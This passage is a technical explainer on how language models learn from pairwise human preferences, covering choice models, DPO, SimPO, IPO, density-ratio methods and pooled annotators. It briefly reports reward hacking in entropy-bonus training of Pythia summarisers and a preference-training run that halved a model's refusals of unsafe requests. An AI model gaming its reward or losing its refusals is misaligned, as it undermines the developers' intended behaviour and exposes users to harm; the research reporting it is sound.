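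The example also shows that the best single item can lie outside the most probable region. The left peak is narrower, so its density is about 2.7 times as high as the right peak's, and the annotator prefers −2.5 to 2.5 in 73% of comparisons. A policy that maximises the learned reward would always return −2.5, while one that samples from p* would return a number from the right peak 60% of the time.

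To sample from p*, a developer needs its normalising constant, which the reward model does not supply. One solution is to drop the separate reward model and use log π, the language model's own log probability, as the reward in the comparison loss. Because π is already normalised, the loss is minimised when π = p*.

### A family of choice models

The Luce rule is only one hypothesis about how people choose. Dumoulin and colleagues extend the result to any rule in which the log-odds of choosing A over B are Ω(A) − Ω(B), where

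Ω(y) = f(y) log p*(y) + g(y)

and f is positive everywhere. The function f controls how strongly a difference in log probability affects the choice, and it may vary from one response to another. The function g adds a bonus or penalty unrelated to p*. Setting f = 1 and g = 0 gives the Luce rule. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, fits the family with a g that depends on the reference model.

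Their second theorem is that if the model's predicted choices use the same f and g as the annotator's actual choices, the loss is lowest when π = p*. Matching every choice probability again leaves one unknown constant, C, and this time it gives

p*(y) = π(y) e^(C/f(y)).

If C were positive, every factor e^(C/f) would exceed 1 and the right side would add up to more than 1. If C were negative, it would add up to less. Both p* and π are probability distributions, so C must be zero.

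This argument needs a normalised model. With a separate reward model and a varying f, the constant can no longer be ignored. For example, if f is one over the length of the response, adding a constant to every reward changes no predicted choice, but it multiplies the implied probability of each response by a factor that grows or shrinks exponentially with its length. The developer would have to find the one constant that makes all the probabilities add up to 1, and nobody can compute that constant for a language model.

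### Length as a test of the choice rule

The Luce rule leads to strange choices when responses vary in length. Imagine an annotator whose p* generates sentences by choosing evenly among ten words at each step. The sentences almost always have 40 words, but once in 10^15 times they stop after 15. Any particular 40-word sentence then has probability 10^−40, while any particular 15-word sentence has probability 10^−15 × 10^−15, or 10^−30. In a direct comparison, the Luce rule therefore favours the short sentence by ten billion to one, even though samples from p* are almost never short. This happens because the long sentences' probability is spread over 10^40 sentences, and the short sentences' probability over only 10^15.

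Dumoulin and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because people have no reason to prefer a short answer just because fewer short answers are possible. They note that real feedback tends to favour longer responses slightly. Their alternative replaces p*(y) in the Luce rule with p*(y)^(1/|y|), the geometric mean of the token probabilities, where |y| is the number of tokens. This corresponds to f(y) = 1/|y| in the family above. In the imaginary case, the long sentence has a geometric mean of 0.1 and the short one 0.01, so the annotator picks the long one 91% of the time.

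They checked both rules with real language models as simulated annotators. They trained one model on sentences under 50 tokens, one on sentences of up to 20 tokens and one on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Each model's distribution was the p* of an annotator, who compared sentences sampled from the first model. The table gives the average probability of choosing a sentence of at most 20 tokens over one of at least 30.

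| Sentences the annotator model learned from | Luce rule | Length-normalised rule |
|---|---|---|
| All lengths below 50 tokens | 99% | 36% |
| Up to 20 tokens | 100% | 100% |
| 30 to 50 tokens | 97% | 5% |

Under the Luce rule, an annotator whose distribution consists of long sentences picks a short sentence over a long one 97% of the time. With length normalisation, it does so only 5% of the time, and each annotator's choices match the kind of sentence it would write.

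The effect reverses when a developer assumes the Luce rule but annotators don't follow it. Suppose annotators are indifferent, so every comparison splits evenly. A model trained to reproduce this under the Luce rule must give every possible response the same probability. Since there are vastly more long strings than short ones, nearly all of its responses would be the maximum length. Length normalisation favours short responses instead. It requires the same average log probability per token for every response, so a response's probability must shrink by a constant factor with each token. If every string of tokens is allowed and there is no maximum length, one-token responses get half of the total probability and two-token responses get a quarter. The comparisons are identical in both cases, so the difference in length comes entirely from the assumed rule. Practical training stops well short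 of either extreme because it starts from a competent model and limits how much that model changes.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, arrived at length normalisation for a different reason. They wanted the reward used in training to match the average log probability per token, which they regard as close to what guides generation. Their method, simple preference optimisation, has no reference model and no separate reward model. Its reward is (β/|y|) log π(y), and its loss for each comparison is

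−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − γ),

where γ is a target margin by which the winner's reward should exceed the loser's. Here β only scales the reward and does not multiply a KL penalty.

Without length normalisation, the model produced long and repetitive text. Across held-out responses, the rank correlation between length and the model's average log probability was 0.82, compared with 0.34 for the full method. On AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model judges answers to general requests, the win rate adjusted for length fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for a model trained from Mistral-7B, and from 32.1% to 19.1% for one that had already received instruction tuning. One would expect these results from fitting the Luce rule to judges who don't penalise length as the rule implies. However, they don't confirm that the judges use the normalised rule, since another correction for length might also have worked.

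Unlike the normalisation, the margin γ does not fit within the family of choice models. When γ is positive, the predicted probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A add up to less than 1, so they do not describe any annotator. The margin also exaggerates preferences. If A wins two thirds of its comparisons with B, a margin of 1 raises the reward gap that minimises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20. Without a margin, a gap of 1.20 would mean that A wins 77% of the time. Meng and colleagues found that as the margin grew, the model ranked held-out pairs more accurately, but the quality of its answers first improved and then declined. They suspect a trade-off between fitting the rewards and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated.

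In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) derive the core of the same method from reinforcement learning. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The policy that maximises E[r] + αH(π), where H is the entropy, is proportional to e^(r/α), so the reward equals α log π plus a constant. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives a comparison loss without a reference model. They stress that length normalisation and the margin don't follow from this derivation, and add both as practical fixes. The two accounts agree on the core loss, but length normalisation is a hypothesis about annotators only in the density-estimation account, where a developer could test it against the annotators' choices. An earlier method, RRHF, also compares average log probabilities, but with a ranking loss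 instead of cross-entropy, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

### Whether annotators have such a distribution

One can object that p* is a useful fiction. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, a developer can exponentiate and normalise the scores of any finite set of responses to get a distribution p*. Calling the scores log probabilities therefore adds no claim that the annotator's choices could confirm or refute.

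Different distributions can produce the same choices. *Preferential Normalizing Flows* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2024) addresses a related problem, how to recover an expert's beliefs as a probability density from comparisons and rankings. In its model, the expert perceives the log density of each option with random noise and picks the option that seems higher. Without noise, the choices can't identify the density, because they reveal only the order of the options, which any increasing transformation of the density preserves. Noise provides a scale, because the expert picks the lower-density option more often when the densities are close. Even then, the choices identify the density only relative to the amount of noise.

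The toy case shows how much this leaves open. With noise of scale s, the Bradley-Terry log-odds are (log p*(A) − log p*(B))/s. The same win rates of 2/3, 6/7 and 3/4 could come from any of these annotators:

| Noise scale s | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Under the Luce rule, s is assumed to be 1. In *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2025), exact recovery requires knowing both the type and level of the noise.

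An estimate of someone's beliefs can be checked against outside data. In a test of the newer method, Mikkola and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, answer 220 comparisons about which houses were more typical of California. They turned the answers into a density over eight features and compared it with real housing data. Some features, such as median income and the average number of rooms, had similar distributions in both. Nobody has a dataset of correct preferences to check p* against.

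*Beyond RLHF* (2025) makes its assumption about the scale explicit. It assumes that there is an ideal language model and that annotators choose in proportion to its probabilities raised to a power γ, which developers usually set between 0 and 1. (This γ corresponds to 1/s and is unrelated to the margin.) The paper defends the assumption by arguing that most theory of preference training already relies on Bradley-Terry, and that earlier proofs take a reward as the goal without justifying it. That criticism of the earlier proofs is fair, but the choice of γ still determines how concentrated the ideal model is. A developer who has only comparisons must choose γ some other way, such as by trying several values and judging the results.

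### Estimating a distribution from few comparisons

Even if p* exists, real data cover almost none of it. Dumoulin and colleagues' sentence experiments used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a limit of 50 tokens per string, which allows about 10^224 possible strings. They used 32,768 comparisons, the same number as in their one-dimensional experiments. They find it puzzling that preference training works with so little data and suggest two explanations. The pretrained model may produce only sensible text, which leaves a much smaller space to learn about. Or training may never capture p*, and a rough indication of the right direction may be enough if something else keeps the model close to its starting point. If the second explanation is right, density estimation does not accurately describe what happens in practice, even though the theorem is correct.

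Newer theory gives a rate of convergence instead of assuming unlimited data. *Beyond RLHF* proves that the forward KL from the ideal model to the trained one is at most a constant divided by the number of comparisons, so doubling the data halves the bound. The proof assumes that the ideal model is one of a finite set of candidates. It also assumes that a candidate's reward errors on responses the ideal model would write are at most a fixed multiple of its errors on the sampled responses. This second assumption replaces the earlier condition that every pair can appear. The constant grows exponentially with the range of log probabilities among responses. That range can be enormous for whole paragraphs, so a developer can't use the bound to work out how many comparisons to collect.

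Direct experiments have so far stayed in low dimensions. The 2025 method of Mikkola and colleagues starts from the winning responses. Supervised training on these alone would not learn p*, because a poor option wins when it is paired with a worse one. If pairs are drawn evenly from A, B and C in the toy case, allowing repeats, the winners are 45% A, 35% B and 20% C, which is flatter than the true (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). For continuous distributions and evenly sampled candidates, Mikkola and colleagues prove that the slope of log p* at each point equals the slope of the winners' log density multiplied by a positive factor that varies from point to point. Their method trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on the winners and losers, then estimates the factor and uses it to correct the flattening.

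They tested the new method on simulated experts in 2 to 16 dimensions, using 1,000 comparisons per dimension. On the five targets with two or four dimensions, it had less than half the error of their 2024 method by one of two measures. In 16 dimensions, its error by the same measure was only 9% lower. They do not guarantee reliable results below about 100 comparisons per dimension. They also warn that sharp estimates become nearly impossible if candidates come from a much wider region than the one the expert favours, especially in higher dimensions. Language is an extreme case of both problems unless a pretrained model has already narrowed the candidates.

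### Whether p* would make a good policy

Dumoulin and colleagues concede that p* may not be a good policy even when it is known exactly, in part because annotators make mistakes when comparing answers. Suppose a question has one right answer and 100 wrong ones, and annotators pick the right answer over any given wrong one 95% of the time. Under the Luce rule, each wrong answer has one nineteenth of the right answer's probability, so the wrong answers together are more than five times as probable as the right one. A model that samples from p* is therefore right only 16% of the time, while a model that maximises reward is always right.

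A different choice rule would avoid this result. If annotators answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the highest possible win rate is 95%, because half of the random answers are wrong. A 95% win rate is then consistent with a p* that gives the wrong answers no probability. So whether it is sensible to sample from the estimated distribution can depend on how the developer explains a 5% error rate.

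A reference model offers a more practical defence, because it usually gives most bad responses very little probability before anyone collects a comparison. Çağatan and Akgün removed that protection when they trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using a learned reward and an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. They divided the entropy term by length, so the target was not exactly the reward model's normalised distribution, but nothing in the objective tied the policy to its starting point. At the learning rate that suited KL-penalised training, training led to reward hacking at all three sizes. With lower rates, the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the middle one, with 2.8 billion parameters, did not improve on its starting point at any strength of the bonus. They ran each setting only once, so the result for the middle size may be partly due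 to chance.

They attribute the difference to what happens when the policy drifts. The KL penalty pulls the policy back, whereas an entropy bonus can reward the drift because it increases as the policy gives its samples less probability, wherever those samples are. SimPO also lacks a reference model, yet its divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small. Meng and colleagues credit small learning rates, varied data and the robustness of pretrained models. Çağatan and Akgün add that SimPO trains on a fixed set of responses instead of searching for new ones.

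*Beyond RLHF* proves its guarantees without any penalty towards a reference model, but adds one to its objectives for use in practice.

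## Direct preference optimisation under both accounts

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces the reward model and the policy step with a single loss on a fixed set of comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this loss from KL-penalised reward maximisation, while Dumoulin and colleagues derive it from density estimation. The program is identical in both cases, but β and the trained model mean different things in each.

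### From the penalised objective to a loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the reward-tilted distribution, π(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards. The term β log Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Substituting the rest into the usual reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

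loss = −log σ( β log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − β log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser)) ).

In the toy case with β = 1, the optimum (0.46, 0.35, 0.19) multiplies the reference model's probabilities for A, B and C by 2.31, 1.15 and 0.38. The logarithms of these factors are 0.84, 0.14 and −0.96, which equal the original rewards (ln 6, ln 3 and 0) minus ln 2.6. Because each reward is lowered by the same amount, the logarithms predict the same choices as the original rewards.

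Writing the reward this way does not restrict which preferences the model can fit, because subtracting β log Z from any reward changes none of the predicted choices and gives a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some model π. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, add that DPO and the two-stage pipeline have the same optimum even when annotators violate the Bradley-Terry model, as long as some finite reward minimises the loss.

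The gradient of the loss shows what each training step does. If r̂ stands for β log(π/π_ref), the gradient is

−β σ(r̂(loser) − r̂(winner)) [∇log π(winner) − ∇log π(loser)].

Each step pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down. The step is weighted by the probability that the model currently gives to the loser being preferred. This weight is 50% at the start of training, when π equals π_ref, and falls to about 5% once the reward gap reaches 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

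### The same loss from the annotator's choices

Dumoulin and colleagues define a family of choice models in which the log-odds of preferring one response to another are the difference in their values of Ω = f log p* + g. The DPO loss corresponds to f = β and g = −β log π_ref. This derivation needs no reward to maximise and no penalty. The general theorem for the family implies that the optimum is p* if annotators use the same f and g.

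Annotators of this kind judge each response by the ratio of its probability under p* to its probability under π_ref, perhaps because they take the basic fluency of the text for granted. With p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the ratios for A, B and C are 3, 1 and 0.2. At β = 1 they prefer A to B 75% of the time, A to C 94% and B to C 83%, and DPO trained on those choices recovers p*.

An annotator who follows the Luce rule with the same p* makes less extreme choices, and DPO then converges to the KL-penalised optimum, proportional to π_ref · (p*)^(1/β). Dumoulin and colleagues checked this on their two-peaked distribution by starting from a broad bell curve and training with β at 1, 4 and 16. The trained models matched the predicted curves.

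| β | DPO optimum for a Luce annotator with p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | How often an improvement-judging annotator with the same p* prefers A to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.9985, 0.0015, almost 0) | 53% |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.35, 0.19) | 75% |
| 4 | (0.26, 0.33, 0.41) | 99% |
| 16 | (0.21, 0.31, 0.48) | almost 100% |

You can't tell from comparisons alone which kind of annotator produced them. The win rates of 2/3, 6/7 and 3/4 fit a Luce annotator with p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), but at β = 1 they fit an improvement-judging annotator with p* = (0.46, 0.35, 0.19) equally well. DPO produces the same model in both cases, so the choice of account has so far changed only the description. That model matches only the second annotator's distribution.

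The accounts differ on what β represents. For a Luce annotator, as in the reward-maximisation view, β is the developer's choice of how strongly to hold the model to its starting point. For an improvement-judging annotator, β is a property of the annotator, and the developer can set it to the wrong value. The improvement assumption is also hard to believe literally, because developers reuse public datasets to train many different models, each with its own π_ref, and the annotators cannot have corrected for all of them when making their choices.

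There is a practical difference when the reference model is already good. Suppose π_ref equals p* and annotators follow the Luce rule. At β = 1, DPO moves the model from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.78, 0.20, 0.02), because it multiplies p* by itself. Someone who wants high reward will be content with this, but someone who wants p* has made a perfect model worse. Dumoulin and colleagues give a variant with f = 1/α and g = (1 − 1/α) log π_ref, whose optimum for a Luce annotator is proportional to

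π_ref^(1−α) · (p*)^α.

If the model already equals p*, this weighted geometric mean leaves it unchanged. In the toy case with α = 1/2, the mean is (0.40, 0.34, 0.26).

### Preferences that look certain

Azar and colleagues object that DPO can lose the protection of the KL penalty. If A beats B in every comparison, the reward gap that best fits the data is infinite, and the optimal policy gives B zero probability however large β is. This can happen even when annotators are far from certain. If A beats B 80% of the time, it still has about an even chance of winning all of the first three comparisons (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If a dataset compares each pair only once, every preference in it appears certain.

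A reward model would also need infinite rewards to fit the same data exactly, but in practice its rewards stay finite because developers regularise it. Azar and colleagues argue that the resulting underfitting keeps the final policy near the reference model. DPO does not train a separate reward model, so it loses this accidental safeguard. The proof that the two methods share an optimum assumes a finite reward, so it does not cover this case.

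A statistician would call the problem overfitting and might add imaginary observations. With half an imaginary win on each side, a single win for A counts as 1.5 wins to 0.5, and the best reward gap is ln 3. Azar and colleagues change the reward instead. Bradley-Terry rewards are on a log-odds scale, where a rise in the win rate from 50% to 73% is worth as much as one from 99% to 99.6%. They replace this with the plain win rate against responses from the sampling distribution, which always lies between 0 and 1. Their method, identity preference optimisation or IPO, minimises

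( log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser)) − 1/(2β) )².

The IPO loss sets a finite target margin for each pair and increases if the margin exceeds that target. The probability ratio between any two responses can exceed its value under the reference model by at most a factor of e^(1/β). In the toy case, the win rates of A, B and C against samples from the reference model are 0.73, 0.59 and 0.35. At β = 0.1, the IPO optimum therefore gives them probabilities of about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.04, while DPO gives A a probability of 0.9985.

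Azar and colleagues tested both methods on policies over three options, with each pair compared once and a consistent ranking. DPO converged to the top option at every penalty strength, whereas IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as the penalty grew. Each policy had only three parameters, so the tests confirm the mathematics but don't show how much the problem matters for language models, which share parameters across prompts and whose training is usually stopped early. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) later compared the methods on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using GPT-4 as the judge. IPO's average win rate was about the same as DPO's on summaries (64.3% against 64.4%) but lower on dialogue (59.2% against 64.3%).

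A fixed margin also has a drawback, which *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. If the reference model gives the loser a high enough probability relative to the winner, the IPO loss can reach zero while the model still ranks the pair wrongly. Suppose the toy dataset has a single comparison, in which A beats C, and the reference model makes C 2.5 times as probable as A. At β = 1, the IPO loss reaches zero when C is still 1.5 times as probable. In the Bayesian account, this is a strong prior outweighing one observation, but a developer who expects training to put winners above losers will not get that result.

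IPO can also be understood without assuming that each response has a fixed score. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) describes a result showing that minimising the IPO loss on fresh comparisons is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium through self-play, in which the model competes with itself for the annotator's preference. Such an equilibrium can exist even when preferences form a cycle.

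### When preferred responses become less likely

DPO can also lower the probability of the responses that annotators preferred. The loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser, so both can fall as long as the loser falls further. Suppose the toy data compare only A with B, and A wins two thirds of the time. At β = 1 the model (0.1, 0.075, 0.825) fits these comparisons perfectly, because A has half its original probability and B a quarter, which gives the correct gap of ln 2. The probability that A and B lost has moved to C, which annotators never compared with either.

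In reward terms, this model implies, without any evidence, that C has a higher reward than A. In statistical terms, the comparisons do not determine C's share of the distribution. The density-estimation theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the comparisons connect every response to every other, which no dataset of text can provide. IPO has the same problem. Azar and colleagues show that infinitely many policies minimise its loss when the reference model can produce a response that the comparisons never include.

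Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and studied where the lost probability goes. In their simplest test, a prompt contains a statement and the model replies with one token to say whether it agrees. They first trained each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

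| Model | Preferred and rejected tokens | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The third result is harmless because the tokens that gain probability mean the same as the preferred one. In the others, training a model to prefer one of two similar answers made it more likely to give an answer with the opposite meaning.

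Razin and colleagues attribute this to how models represent tokens. A model stores a vector for each token and scores the token by how well that vector aligns with the model's internal state. A DPO step moves the state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction cancels what the two words share, including much of what makes "No" a negative answer. The remaining direction may align better with "Yes" than with "No". For longer responses, Razin and colleagues use the model's internal states to score how similar the two responses in a pair are, and pairs with high scores contribute most to displacement.

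The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference training to try to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the SORRY-Bench test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses were most similar prevented the fall, and worked better than adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses, a common remedy.

IPO produced similar displacement in the one-token tests, so an infinite reward gap is not the cause. Neither derivation of DPO predicts the effect, because both describe the optimum under full coverage, not the path that training takes on sparse data. The practical advice to compare clearly different responses comes from studying the network itself.

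### Estimating the distribution of winners

Some newer methods drop the choice model. They divide the data into preferred and rejected responses and estimate how much more common a response is in the preferred group than in the rejected group. Their target is the distribution of preferred responses, p⁺, which differs from p*. If annotators in the toy case compare the three pairs equally often, A's share of the wins is (2/3 + 6/7)/3, or 51%. The full distribution p⁺ is (0.51, 0.36, 0.13), whereas p* is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

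The distribution of winners also depends on which responses the developer chose to compare. If both responses in each pair are independent samples from the reference model, then

p⁺(y) = 2 π_ref(y) × (win rate of y against the reference model).

This gives (0.29, 0.36, 0.35) in the toy case. The annotator's least favourite response makes up over a third of the winners because the reference model produces it so often. One could sample from this distribution without training, by drawing two responses and keeping the one the annotator picks. It is a modest target because, even if annotators never err, the better of two samples beats a new one only two thirds of the time, as each of the three is equally likely to be the best.

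Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, introduced a method of this kind, DDRO, which needs only a label of "preferred" or "unpreferred" for each response. They assume that the reference model is a mixture of the two groups,

π_ref = t p⁺ + (1 − t) p⁻,

where p⁻ is the distribution of rejected responses and t is the share of preferred ones. Any guess π for p⁺ then implies a guess for p⁻, namely (π_ref − tπ)/(1 − t). Training adjusts π so that the two guesses together classify the labelled responses as well as possible. With t = 1/2, for example, the implied probability that a response is a preferred one is π(y)/(2π_ref(y)). Higuchi and Suzuki prove that the model converges to p⁺ as data accumulate, however annotators make their choices.

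They describe this as convergence to true human preferences, but the phrase has a narrow meaning here. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) state in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* that "true human preference" refers to the distribution of preferred data. This distribution exists even when preferences form a cycle, but it does not record the cycle. The method also replaces an assumption about annotators with the assumption that winning and losing responses average to the reference model's distribution. When the three toy pairs are equally common, winners and losers average to one third each, which does not match the reference model's (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). One of Higuchi and Suzuki's datasets pairs the best of four responses with a random one, and nothing ensures that these responses average to the output of the Pythia and LLaMA models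 they trained.

DDRO was also unstable in its original form. The ratio p⁻/p⁺ has no upper limit and becomes very large for responses that are common among the losers but almost absent among the winners. Higuchi and Suzuki saw spikes in the gradient and limited them by passing each loss through another function. Takahashi and colleagues note that the convergence proof no longer applies to the modified loss. Their alternative, RDRO, estimates p⁺/π_ref. Under the mixture assumption this ratio cannot exceed 1/t, so with t = 1/2 training stops raising a preferred response's probability once it has doubled.

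The change also improves the error bound. DDRO's bound contains the factor 1/m², where m is the smallest probability that p⁺ gives to any response. For the 40-word sentences in the earlier example, each with probability 10^−40, this factor is 10^80. RDRO's bound does not contain it. However, both bounds measure error as a squared difference between probabilities, and the probabilities of long responses are so small that two very different models could be almost identical by this measure.

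In Higuchi and Suzuki's experiments, DDRO matched or beat two other methods for individually labelled responses on four of five benchmarks. It also did as well as DPO or slightly better, although they had discarded the information about which responses were paired. Takahashi and colleagues later trained newer models on a dataset with a preferred and a rejected response for each prompt, and tested them on AlpacaEval. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) is an established method for individually labelled responses.

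| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 5.3% | 8.2% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| DDRO | 5.2% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| RDRO | 5.3% | 8.8% | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| DPO | 7.1% | 12.4% | 10.1% | 16.0% |
| SimPO | 6.6% | 12.6% | 9.8% | 15.9% |

DPO and SimPO, which use the pairing, did clearly better on the Qwen models and worse on the Llama models. RDRO outperformed DDRO only on a second dataset, which had one labelled response per prompt. On the largest model, RDRO reached 17.3% on that dataset, compared with 15.7% for DDRO and 9.3% for KTO. Dropping the Bradley-Terry model thus gave no consistent benefit with paired data, but the ratio methods are useful when developers have only individual labels.

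Xiao and colleagues aim at the distribution of winners with a method they call direct imitation learning, or DIL. A reward of log(p⁺/π_ref) makes p⁺ the KL-penalised optimum at β = 1. Estimating that ratio from the data and writing it in terms of the model leads to the loss

−π(winner)/π_ref(winner) + ½ (π(loser)/π_ref(loser))².

The derivation requires samples from the reference model in the second term, but Xiao and colleagues use the rejected responses instead. This substitution changes the target. When the three toy pairs are equally common, the loss is lowest at about (0.61, 0.32, 0.07), not at the winners' distribution of (0.51, 0.36, 0.13).

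They also argue that standard preference training already imitates the winners. Their proof replaces the reference model with a distribution that gives each response in a given pair a probability of one half. Without that replacement, the claim fails in the toy case, where the KL-penalised optimum at β = 1 is (0.46, 0.35, 0.19). They also show that DPO fits their framework if the losers are independent samples from the reference model. Its optimum at β = 1 would then be p⁺, so the same DPO loss can have a third target, depending on where the data came from.

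On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DIL raised the score of a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters from 46.3% to 49.0%, while DPO lowered it to 38.7%. The probability of preferred responses also fell less under DIL than under DPO or SimPO. GPT-4 favoured DIL's outputs over the preferred responses themselves in 60% of comparisons on summaries and 65% on dialogue. A model that reproduced the distribution of preferred responses exactly would win half of these comparisons, whoever the judge, so the higher win rates count against imitation as the explanation for DIL's performance.

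## Annotators who disagree

The choice models in the previous sections describe a single annotator. In practice, developers pool judgements from many people, often without recording who made which, and fit one model to all of them. Pooling is the main example Dumoulin and colleagues give of annotator misspecification, a mismatch between the choice model assumed in training and the way annotators choose. Pooling creates this mismatch even if every annotator follows the Luce choice rule, because two people with opposite tastes don't choose like one person with both.

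### Two coffee drinkers and one reward model

Suppose two customers help a café decide how to serve its coffee, each answering half of the comparisons. One prefers iced coffee and has p* = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) over cold, lukewarm and hot. The other prefers hot coffee and has p* = (0.05, 0.25, 0.70). The average of their distributions is (0.375, 0.25, 0.375), which gives lukewarm the lowest probability.

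One person with that average distribution would choose lukewarm over cold 40% of the time. In the pooled data, lukewarm beats cold 55% of the time, because the iced-coffee drinker chooses it in 26% of these comparisons and the hot-coffee drinker in 83%. If w is each annotator's share of the comparisons, the probabilities that A beats B are:

one person with mixed tastes: Σ w p(A) / [Σ w p(A) + Σ w p(B)]

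two people pooled: Σ w [p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))]

The first formula averages the customers' tastes and then compares the drinks, while the second compares the drinks for each customer and then averages the results. The lukewarm drink ranks well in the pooled comparisons because each customer strongly prefers it to the drink they dislike.

By symmetry, lukewarm also beats hot 55% of the time, and cold and hot split evenly. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices gives about (0.31, 0.38, 0.31). Lukewarm ranks first, though it is neither customer's favourite, and a policy that maximised this reward would always serve it. The fitted model reproduces all three win rates exactly, so one could not tell from the training loss that there were two customers. This exact fit depends on the symmetry of the example. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025)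 proves that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of several.

Dumoulin and colleagues, who introduced the coffee illustration, tested it on their two-peaked distribution. Training had recovered that distribution from the choices of a single simulated annotator. This time they gave each peak to a separate annotator and pooled the choices, 40% from one and 60% from the other. The trained model missed both peaks and favored outputs between them, the equivalent of lukewarm coffee.

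They repeated the test with the language models from their length experiment. The short-sentence and long-sentence models were the annotators, and the third model, trained on all lengths, supplied 32,768 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the program picked one annotator at random and recorded that annotator's choice under the length-normalised rule. After training on these choices, the third model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator did.

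A control experiment shows that pooling was responsible. Dumoulin and colleagues labelled a second dataset with one annotator whose distribution was the average of the short and long models' distributions. A model trained on this dataset produced mostly short and long sentences, with few in between.

The result does not exactly parallel the coffee example, because medium length was not the pool's favourite. Averaging the win rates that Dumoulin and colleagues report for each annotator shows that the pool preferred short sentences to medium ones 60% of the time, short to long 53%, and medium to long 57%. The starting model already wrote medium-length sentences, and the pooled preferences may have been too weak to change that.

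### Pooled training as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe the same problem in terms of reward. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week or the instructions the annotator received. They prove that a reward model fitted to such data ranks responses by their Borda count. In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate points for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Here it is the share of comparisons a response wins against the alternatives, averaged over annotators.

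The proof starts from the minimum of the training loss, where the derivative with respect to each reward is zero. This requires each response's predicted average win rate to equal its actual one. A response with a higher reward always has a higher predicted average, so the rewards rank the responses in the same order as their actual win rates. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can assign any score to any response, and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

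The Borda count can differ from average reward because it mostly doesn't reflect how strong people's preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it equals a response's average percentile across each person's ranking. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, the average gain is 1.2 units, but the information loses 80% of its comparisons, so training removes it. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme views decide the outcome.

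The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the iced-coffee drinker always chose cold, instead of choosing it over lukewarm 74% of the time and over hot 93% of the time, cold would overtake lukewarm in the pooled ranking.

The winner can also depend on which responses the developer chose to compare. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when no Bradley-Terry model fits the choices, training finds the one with the lowest average KL divergence from the true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common groups of users and three responses. Raising the third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data.

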